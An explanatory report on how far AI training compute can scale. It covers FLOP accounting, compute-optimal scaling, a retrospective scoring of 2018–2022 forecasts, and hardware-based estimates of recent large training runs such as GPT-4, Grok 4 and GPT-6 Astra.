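# How much further training compute for large AI models can grow: cost, hardware, power and data through the next hundredfold increase

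## What training compute is and what a hundredfold increase means

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed.) Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of AI training runs, described compute in 2024 as the best available predictor of a model's broad capabilities, and developers have increased it accordingly. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3×10^23 FLOP. The largest runs of 2026 used something like 1.3×10^27, roughly four thousand times as many.

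Whether developers can increase training compute by a further factor of a hundred depends on money, chips, electricity and data. In this report, the *starting run* stands for the largest training runs of 2026, at 1.3×10^27 FLOP, and the *target run* is a hundred times larger, at 1.3×10^29 FLOP.

The compute figure for the starting run is an outside estimate, inferred mainly from hardware, and could be off by a factor of two or three. That range may be too narrow, because Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, puts the error at a factor of three either way for well-documented runs and a factor of ten where the evidence is a leak or the size of a data center. The largest known run in Epoch AI's own summary is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The estimate for the starting run is 2.6 times that.

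### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and the training software slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate.

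The software makes this adjustment once per batch, a large group of tokens that it processes in parallel. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, in batches of 3.2 million tokens, or about 94,000 updates. Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because thousands of chips can share the work within a batch but the updates have to happen in sequence. Each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced.

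Developers train models further after pretraining, and a growing part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Training compute covers all these stages.

### Two ways to count

The standard estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

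training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15×10^23 FLOP. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al.) lists 3.14×10^23, from a slightly more exact parameter count. Both figures come from the same rule, so their agreement confirms little beyond the arithmetic.

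The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues put attention at under 10 percent of the total for the models of their time, but its share grows with the length of text a model handles at once. The rule counts only active parameters because sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the model may not learn from every token it generates. Generating a token during an attempt takes two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes four more.

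The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is often 30 to 50 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time) for 72 days, using about 4×10^25 FLOP. An H100 peaks at around 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so that many chips at full speed would have performed about 10^26 operations in 72 days. The run's utilization was therefore about 40 percent.

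### Where another factor of a hundred could come from

Training compute can grow only if at least one term in the hardware formula grows. Utilization can add little, since a run at 40 percent of peak could gain at most a factor of 2.5. In its breakdown of past growth, Epoch AI found that utilization improved by only about 1.1x a year, based on just 22 models. The rest of the increase has to come from more chips, faster chips, longer runs, or lower numerical precision.

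Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits, which lets the same chip do more operations per second. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The estimate used for the starting run assumes that developers already use 8 bits, and a move to 4 bits might bring roughly one more doubling. Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so some of the growth in recorded FLOP comes from faster, less precise arithmetic.

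Longer training runs have added a lot of compute but can add little more. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, though the interval around that estimate is wide, from 6 to 14 months. Chips and methods keep improving, so a developer who waits and starts later on better hardware would overtake one who started too early. Extending a three-month run to nine months would triple its compute, but this gain could not be repeated.

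The rest of the increase has to come from more and faster chips. Between 2018 and the time of Epoch AI's breakdown, the number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year and the speed of each chip grew 1.41x a year. Five more years at that rate would make each chip 5.6 times faster. With the threefold longer run, a hundredfold increase would then require six times as many chips, or about three times as many if 4-bit training works well.

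Finishing the starting run in 90 days at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization would take about 210,000 H100s, and the target run would take about 21 million. The largest known data center in November 2026 had computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

### Why data and model size each grow tenfold

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. The compute-optimal choice is the combination of model size and amount of text that gives the lowest prediction error. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated it by training more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. The paper concluded that model size and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

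DeepMind then tested the prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as its existing 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Gopher. It answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. Gopher was trained on about 1.1 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 on about 1.7, both far below Chinchilla's 20.

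The reasoning behind equal growth is short. Hoffmann and colleagues modeled prediction error as a fixed floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as parameters (N) increase and one that shrinks as tokens (D) increase:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A given compute budget fixes the product of N and D, so increasing one means reducing the other. Loss is lowest where a small shift of budget between them no longer helps. At that point, N grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), and D as compute to the power α/(α+β). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation and notes that the measured values of α and β are nearly equal. Both powers are therefore about one half, so a hundredfold increase in compute raises the best N and D about tenfold each. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections show the same pattern, pairing 1 trillion parameters with 21.2 trillion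 tokens and 1.27×10^26 FLOP, and 10 trillion parameters with 216 trillion tokens and 1.30×10^28 FLOP.

The amount of new data a hundredfold increase requires depends heavily on those exponents. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three fitting methods put the exponent for data at 0.54, which would mean 12 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.27, which would mean only 3.5 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of that gap to a flaw in the earlier experiments, which used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan by which updates get smaller over a run) for runs of every length. Equal growth has held up better, but applying it here is an extrapolation, since the target run is more than 200,000 times larger than Chinchilla.

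In practice, 20 tokens per parameter is closer to a minimum than a norm. Developers often train smaller models on far more tokens than that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because a small model is cheaper to run once customers are using it. Sparse models also need more tokens per active parameter, perhaps three to six times as many, because they have far more parameters to train than any one token uses. The table shows both runs at the classic ratio of 20 and at 120 tokens per active parameter, a plausible figure for a large sparse model.

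| | Starting run | Target run |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.3×10^27 FLOP | 1.3×10^29 FLOP |
| Dense model, 20 tokens per parameter | 3.3 trillion parameters, 66 trillion tokens | 33 trillion parameters, 660 trillion tokens |
| Sparse model, 120 tokens per active parameter | 1.3 trillion active parameters, 160 trillion tokens | 13 trillion active parameters, 1,600 trillion tokens |
| H100s needed for 90 days (8-bit, 40 percent utilization) | 210,000 | 21 million |

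All of this concerns pretraining. A developer who used much of the target run's compute for reinforcement learning would need less existing text and many more tasks to train on.

### Two steps already taken

Training compute has grown by nearly this much twice before. It rose about 65-fold in just under three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and Epoch AI estimates took 2×10^25 FLOP to train. It rose about 65-fold again in a little over three years from GPT-4 to the starting run. The hundredfold increase from the starting run to the target run is therefore the largest of the three, both proportionally and in absolute terms.

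Between those endpoints, training compute grew about 4.4x a year up to GPT-4 and about 3.6x a year since. Raising or lowering the compute estimate for the second period's starting run by up to a factor of 2.5 would put the later rate anywhere between 2.7x and 4.8x a year, a range too wide to establish a slowdown.

A new product name does not always mean a hundredfold increase in training compute. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before, but GPT-5 broke that pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Continuing the pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining.

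### How long a hundredfold increase takes

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year takes log(100)/log(g) years to increase a hundredfold. Four growth rates are useful here, each for a different quantity.

| Growth per year | What has grown at about that rate | Time to 100x | Counting from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | Compute of the largest language-model runs, since 2020 | 2.9 years | 2029 |
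| 3.3x | Capacity of the largest single data center, since August 2024 | 3.9 years | 2030 |
| 2.5x | Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 5 years | 2031 |
| 1.4x | Speed of the individual chips in large runs, since 2018 | 14 years | 2040 |

The top rate comes from Epoch AI's dashboard. Its 90 percent interval is 4x to 6x a year, so a hundredfold increase could take from 2.6 to 3.3 years, with a central estimate of 2.9. The data-center rate is based on a doubling time of seven months, which Epoch AI measured from the record-holding sites. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You calculated the chip-sales rate for Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. The bottom row shows what would happen if developers replaced old chips with new ones but never used more chips or longer runs.

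The rates cannot all continue together indefinitely. If the largest run grows 5x a year while chip sales grow 2.5x, the share of the world's new computing power that the run uses doubles every year. This can go on for a while when the share is small, and most of the disagreement about dates is about how long. Uncertainty about the starting run's compute matters less. An error of a factor of three moves the date by about eight months if compute grows 5x a year, and by about 14 months if it grows 2.5x.

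### What "limit" can mean

Arguments about whether scaling will "hit a limit" often run together three claims that need different evidence.

A run may be physically impossible, whatever the budget or delay. The closest thing to such a limit comes from the sequence of updates described above, because each update takes some minimum time and a run has to finish within months. In its 2024 analysis of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimated that this "latency wall" would stop runs between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. The lower figure is more than 20 times the compute of the target run. The estimate assumes roughly current networks and batch sizes, so better engineering could raise the limit.

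A training run that is impossible by 2030 may still be possible by 2035, because factories, power lines and data centers take years to build. Epoch AI estimated that a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP, slightly more than the target run, would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity the tightest constraint and chip production the next.

Finally, a run may be possible but not worth the money. Epoch AI left open whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that scaling on that path would take. Spending also affects when a run becomes possible, because a company willing to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead could get considerably more electricity than the forecasts for existing grids allow.

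## Forecasts made between 2018 and 2022, checked against what happened

Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers published estimates of how long training compute could keep growing and what would stop it. Most got the dates wrong. Those who extended the growth trend predicted far too much compute, while those who looked for a limit in chips, data or theory mostly expected it too soon.

Many of these forecasts measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and the starting run took about 15 million.

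### Extending a trend of elevenfold growth a year

OpenAI's forecast in *AI and compute* (2018) set off much of the debate. The paper estimated the compute used to produce well-known AI results, either from the network's operations or from the hardware, and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. It found that the compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11x a year. OpenAI thought this growth could continue for several more years if there was an economic incentive. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five more years using only proven hardware.

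Growth in training compute had nearly stopped. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in late 2017, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3, two and a half years later, took only twice as much. According to a forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Growth then picked up again, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that compute for language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

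Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, placed OpenAI's trend line at just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021. Extended from there, the line reaches 1.6×10^27 FLOP in March 2023, about 80 times what GPT-4 used and slightly more than the starting run. By mid-2026 it reaches about 5×10^30 FLOP, nearly 40 times the target run.

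OpenAI's own account of the period suggests that the rate could not last because much of the 300,000-fold increase came from a very low starting point, and a field can go from two chips to thousands only once. AlexNet, the image classifier that opened the period in 2012, trained for under a week on two consumer graphics cards. Most results up to 2014 used one to eight chips, and large ones in the next two years used 10 to 100. Researchers then found ways to make many more chips work in parallel.

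Ryan Carey's reply came two months after OpenAI's analysis and asked how long anyone could pay for such growth. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used a simple formula:

years left = years per tenfold rise in cost × log10(largest affordable run / current cost)

Carey took a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure in OpenAI's original wording according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). With compute prices falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million. Carey capped a private run at $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and a government run at $200 billion, 1 percent of US GDP. Companies could then keep up for 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government for about 5 to 6. Specialized chips that cut prices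 a further thousandfold would add three or four years. (An algebra slip in the footnotes makes these dates three to six months too late, which hardly matters.)

Carey presented the result as an upper bound, and it held. But lack of money did not end the trend. Under Carey's forecast, spending would have reached the private ceiling of $20 billion between spring 2022 and early 2023. GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, 1/400 of that ceiling, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a forum post that compares forecasts.

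Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022 with cloud prices, at about $450 per petaflop/s-day. If compute kept growing on OpenAI's trend, the largest training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. That date moved to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. They also estimated that if data centers received 35 million AI processors a year, a single model at the end of 2025 would need all of them for three years. Ten times as many processors would have delayed that point by only one year. They expected communication between processors to become a bottleneck too, and called it arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

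Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend of training compute growing 11x a year would break within two or three years at most, and perhaps already had. That was correct. They also expected AI progress to depend less on more compute and more on better algorithms and narrower applications, and this forecast has held up poorly. They had shown that growth of 11x a year could not continue, but growth of 5x a year can continue for much longer before reaching the same limits. If the cost of a training run started at $4.6 million in 2020, their preferred estimate for GPT-3, and rose 3.5x a year, as Epoch AI finds training costs have, it would not reach US GDP until about 2033.

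Their estimate for the next model was much more accurate than the trend line. They calculated that training a GPT-4 with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that training the real GPT-4 took about 230,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $50 million.

In 2020, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* similarly warned that the compute demands of then-current trends would rapidly become technically and economically prohibitive. The claim is hard to check because it has no date or training run size attached.

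### The conflict inside the 2020 scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their scaling laws for prediction error, or loss, could not both hold for much larger models. Loss is proportional to C^−0.050 when a developer spends compute (C) optimally, and to D^−0.095 when data (D) is the limit.

The conflict arose because the paper's optimal recipe used so little data. In its results, the data needed for efficient training grew only as C^0.26, where C is training compute. Under the paper's law relating loss to data, the lowest loss that this much data allows falls as roughly C^−0.03. The predicted loss falls faster than that, so it eventually drops below the limit, and a model would then have to predict text better than its training data allows.

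Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. That is less than three times the training compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced a few months later. They warned that the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way because it depends heavily on the exact exponents. The rounded constants printed in the paper give about 10^5 petaflop/s-days.

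They wrote that the most obvious explanation was that the laws break down at or before this point. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, after which loss would level off. Models have kept improving since, although GPT-4 used more compute than the upper end of the range and the starting run used about 1,500 times the central figure.

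The compute-optimal work of Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 removed the conflict. Under their error equation, the predicted loss can never fall below the limit set by the data, and data grows roughly as C^0.5. With Kaplan's data exponent, that limit would then fall as about C^−0.048, almost as fast as the predicted loss. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a similar rate of data growth, C^0.54, was needed to keep overfitting (memorizing the training data instead of learning general patterns) under control, but they still recommended a slower rate.

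The learning-rate schedules mentioned earlier explain part of Kaplan's low estimate, but the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters probably explains more. They left out embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up most of a very small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists both counts for a series of models. The smallest has 5.2 million parameters in total but 0.33 million by Kaplan's method, and the largest has 902 million in total but 826 million by Kaplan's method. Model size therefore grows 174-fold across the series by the full count and about 2,500-fold by Kaplan's. Understating the size of small models makes the best model size appear to rise faster with compute, which leaves less of the compute budget for data.

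*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that Hoffmann's way of dividing compute between model size and training data reaches the same loss with 1.75 times less compute for models the size of GPT-2, and four times less for models the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. The apparent limit near GPT-3 came largely from dividing compute inefficiently.

### What companies could spend and what they did spend

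In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), Andy Jones estimated that GPT-3's compute cost about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. Jones thought a company with such a budget could plausibly spend $1 billion or more right away on a run a hundred times larger. Jones used "overhang" to mean the gap between what GPT-3 had cost and what companies could spend, and expected GPT-3 to trigger projects of that size with "timelines measured in months".

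Companies had the money, but the projects took years. Nine months after the post, Jones wrote in the comments that progress had fallen substantially short of his forecast, and that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than expected. GPT-4, which used about 65 times GPT-3's compute, arrived 32 months after the post. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used more than 100 times GPT-3's compute.

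Jones's forecasts about the obstacles were more accurate. Jones considered a training run a thousand times larger, estimated that it would need about 10 trillion tokens, and judged that developers could find them. Jones also put the price of compute between $25 per petaflop/s-day, on the cheapest suitable hardware, and $1,000, at the prices behind the GPT-3 estimate. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 imply a price of about $215, which is within that range.

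Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast spending on training runs for a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy. The report combined this forecast with hardware prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when enough compute would be available, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra expected the most expensive run to cost about $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. After that, Cotra expected spending to double about every two years, up to a cap of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

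Two rough checks suggest that Cotra's $1 billion forecast for 2025 was roughly right, although Cotra had become somewhat less confident in it by 2022. Increasing GPT-4's $50 million cost by 3.5x a year gives about $2 billion for 2025. Pricing Grok 4's compute at GPT-4's cost per FLOP, adjusted for cheaper chips, gives about $400 million.

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, expected much less. GPT-4's training cost had already passed their forecast for the most expensive run in 2024 by the end of 2022. A commenter on the comparison post gives the forecasters' median for 2030 as $100 million and their 95th percentile as $250 million. Grok 4 probably passed both in 2025. The forecasters answered before ChatGPT came out and before anyone outside OpenAI knew much about GPT-4, but GPT-3 was already two years old.

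### Running out of good text

In October 2022 the main concern moved from money to data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the supply of text. The largest language dataset held about 2 trillion words, and dataset size was doubling every 16 months. The paper defined high-quality text as text that had passed a filter for usefulness, such as peer review, editing or readers' votes. It estimated the supply of such text by counting digitized books, scientific papers and public code, then assuming that these make up 30 to 50 percent of a good dataset. This gave a stock of 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing by 4 or 5 percent a year.

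Datasets would catch up with that supply around 2024, and almost certainly before 2027. Lower-quality text would last until somewhere between 2030 and 2050.

Two years later, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* replaced the group's first date with a later one, 2028, for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models at least as well as curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. Experiments also showed that models can train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

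Developers may well have used most of the books and papers that Villalobos and colleagues counted, but the slowdown those researchers thought might follow did not happen. The nine trillion words in their estimate are about 12 trillion tokens, while the starting run would have processed 66 to 160 trillion at the ratios used earlier, including any repeats. In their 2022 paper, they had listed better ways of extracting good text from poor sources as one of the things that could make their forecast wrong.

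### How the forecasts scored

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018 | Growth of about 11x a year could last several more years | Less than one doubling in 2018–2021, then about 5x a year | Far too fast |
| Carey, July 2018 | That growth is affordable for at most 3.5 to 10 years | It stopped early, well below the spending ceiling | Bound held, for another reason |
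| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | Scaling laws fail near 10^4 petaflop/s-days; loss may level off | Later work revised the laws; the starting run used 15 million | Right about the laws, wrong about a plateau |
| Jones, July 2020 | Projects 100 times GPT-3 within months | About 65 times after 32 months | Right about money, too early |
| Cotra, 2020 | A $1 billion run in 2025 | Roughly $0.4 to 2 billion | About right |
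| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | The 11x trend breaks by about 2025; compute matters less | The trend had already broken; compute kept growing about 5x a year | Right about the trend, too pessimistic about compute |
| Tournament median, 2022 | Costliest run in 2030: $100 million | Probably passed by 2025 | Far too low |
| Villalobos and colleagues, October 2022 | High-quality text runs out before 2026 | Filtering and repetition stretched the supply | Too early |

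Eight forecasts are a small sample, and they are not independent. Carey's forecast and Lohn and Musser's both relied on OpenAI's trend line. Dario Amodei co-wrote both OpenAI's analysis and the Kaplan paper, and Jared Kaplan commented on Lohn and Musser's draft. The group that made the 2022 data forecast also supplies most of the figures used to judge the others. Those figures are estimates, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute or cost. An error of a factor of two or three could change the verdict on Cotra's forecast, but OpenAI's trend line and the tournament median would still be wrong.

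### Where the errors came from

Growth rates caused the largest errors. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that training costs rose about 3.1x a year between 2009 and July 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.3x to 3.6x. Lohn and Musser's base case had costs rising 11x a year, because it used OpenAI's trend and held prices constant. At that rate, any budget runs out within a few years, and even a large error in the budget barely changes the date when it does.

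Forecasts of chip prices erred in the other direction, because hardware improved faster than expected. Lohn and Musser's most optimistic case assumed that compute per dollar would double every two years, but Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Cotra expected about 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, and GPT-4's estimated cost implies that OpenAI got roughly that in 2022. Falling prices matter more when compute grows more slowly. If training compute grows 5x a year, Epoch AI's figure of a 49 percent annual gain in performance per dollar cuts cost growth to about 3.4x a year. After five years, the final run costs about a seventh of what it would have cost without those gains.

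Some budget forecasts were too high and others too low. Jones identified enough money for a hundredfold increase but underestimated how long companies would take to commit it. The tournament forecasters seem to have expected companies to make little attempt at such an increase. Cotra, who forecast an explicit year-by-year path, was the most accurate, though a single good result may be luck.

The data forecast predicted a shortage too early because the supply of usable text depended partly on technique. Villalobos and colleagues measured the text that developers considered good in 2022, and developers then learned to use more of what they had. A limit that depends on current practice will often move once it starts to constrain developers, though not necessarily far enough.

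This record gives reason to doubt both that compute will keep growing at its current rate and that growth will soon stop abruptly. On a logarithmic scale, the current rate of 5x a year is about two-thirds as fast as OpenAI's trend. If growth slowed by the same proportion again, it would fall to about 2.9x a year. The hundredfold increase would then take 4.3 years instead of 2.9, and the target run would move from 2029 to late 2030.

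## Records of actual training runs: size, hardware and length

Estimates of how fast training compute is growing depend on figures for individual runs, which the companies behind the largest runs rarely publish. Meta released enough detail about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to check its compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly do not release such detail, so outsiders estimate compute from leaked chip counts, executives' remarks and test scores. The resulting records are fairly reliable for how fast the largest runs have grown since 2020, but much less reliable for the size of any particular run in 2025 or 2026.

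### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI's researchers use a developer's own compute figure when there is one. Otherwise they prefer to count operations from the model's size and training data, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database. If those details are missing too, they multiply chips by speed, utilization and time, which takes more guesswork. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported only that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning days of work by one V100, an older Nvidia chip. The researchers assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a peak of 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s, and 30 percent utilization:

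2,500 × 1.25×10^14 × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

Training cost can replace chip-days in estimating compute, but the estimate is rough. In a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic told a writer that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch AI used the cost to estimate that training took between 1.1×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

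When a company discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each of several standard tests, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute would produce the undisclosed model's score. It takes the median across tests as its estimate. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of some models and tried to estimate it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2.

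This method tends to overstate the compute of newer models, because better techniques let them reach the same score with less. It also doesn't work for reasoning models, which score higher by doing more work per question, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI therefore gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An estimate derived from test scores also can't be evidence that more compute raises test scores.

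Besides its error grades of factors of three and ten, Epoch AI has a third, a factor of 31 either way, and gives GPT-4 as an example of it. Taken literally, that range means GPT-4's compute could be anywhere from about twice GPT-3's to more than Grok 4's. The leaked hardware details make both ends of the range implausible, but those details are secondhand.

Records of training runs are incomplete. Of 70 notable base models from 2023, only 44 had a compute estimate, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Models that a company never announces do not appear in the records, and the others appear late. Greg Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. OpenAI released it seven months later.

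### Seven runs and the evidence for each

The quality grades in this table reflect how much of each figure comes from the developer.

| Run and release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware and length | Basis of the estimate | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.14×10^23 | Chip count and length unpublished | OpenAI's own count of operations | High |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | About 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days | Leaked hardware details | Low |
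| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 16,384 H100s for 72 days | Published model size and data | High |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 6.4×10^25, perhaps several times more | Unknown | Benchmark scores | Very low |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About 5×10^26 | No full account published | Epoch AI's estimate | Medium |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | About 1.3×10^27 | Assumed: equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months | Guess at the power available | Very low |
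| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Roughly 1 to 2×10^27 | Over 100,000 Blackwell chips; 90 to 120 days in the press | Company chip count, unsourced length | Low |

The reported hardware, length and compute of the GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B runs are roughly consistent with each other. Transformer reported that the GPT-4 hardware details come from leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. An A100 peaks at about 3.1×10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 25,000 of them running for 95 days would reach 2.1×10^25 FLOP at 33 percent utilization, which is normal for a run of that size. For Llama 3.1 405B, the more exact chip count in Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* gives 38 percent utilization, close to the earlier result.

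The GPT-4.5 estimate of 6.4×10^25 FLOP is the least reliable among the older models because it is based only on benchmark scores. However, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the model cost only slightly less than Grok 4, and elsewhere uses roughly two-fifths of Grok 4's cost. At Grok 4's price per operation, either cost would imply at least 2×10^26 FLOP. The choice of estimate greatly affects growth rates. The compute used in OpenAI's largest run grew 1.8x a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 on the benchmark-based estimate, but about 4.5x a year if GPT-4.5 used 4×10^26 FLOP.

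Transformer noted that some observers estimated one xAI training run at 10^27 FLOP, while others put it closer to 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is between the two.

The evidence is least direct for Claude Mythos, although it is one of the models behind the starting run. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute or chip count. The outside estimate assumes that the run used 300 megawatts of the roughly 1 to 2 gigawatts that a leading AI company probably had in late 2025. That would power about 200,000 H100s, or Amazon chips with similar total computing power. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, three months of training gives 1.3×10^27 FLOP. Every input is plausible, but none is specific to Mythos, and doubling the assumed power would double the estimate.

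### Working through GPT-6 Astra

The evidence for Astra's hardware is better. In a September 2026 post quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Nvidia's chief executive wrote that OpenAI had trained it on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". It is unclear whether that figure counts chips or racks, because NVLink72 refers to a rack of 72 chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million chips, far more than any known training cluster.

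OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Stratechery that the GPT-6 Astra training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the run its largest ever and said it took place at the company's Stargate site in Texas. Neither source gives an upper limit, so the actual number of GPUs could be 110,000 or 150,000.

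A Blackwell GPU of this type peaks at about 5×10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, 2.5 times the speed of an H100. With 40 percent utilization and a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the calculation is:

100,000 × 5×10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 = 1.6×10^27 FLOP

A 120-day run gives 2.1×10^27. The table varies precision and utilization, keeping the chip count at 100,000.

| Precision and utilization | 90 days | 120 days |
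|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50 percent | 1.9×10^27 | 2.6×10^27 |
| 8-bit, 40 percent | 1.6×10^27 | 2.1×10^27 |
| 8-bit, 30 percent | 1.2×10^27 | 1.6×10^27 |
| 16-bit, 40 percent | 0.8×10^27 | 1.0×10^27 |
| 4-bit, 40 percent | 3.1×10^27 | 4.1×10^27 |

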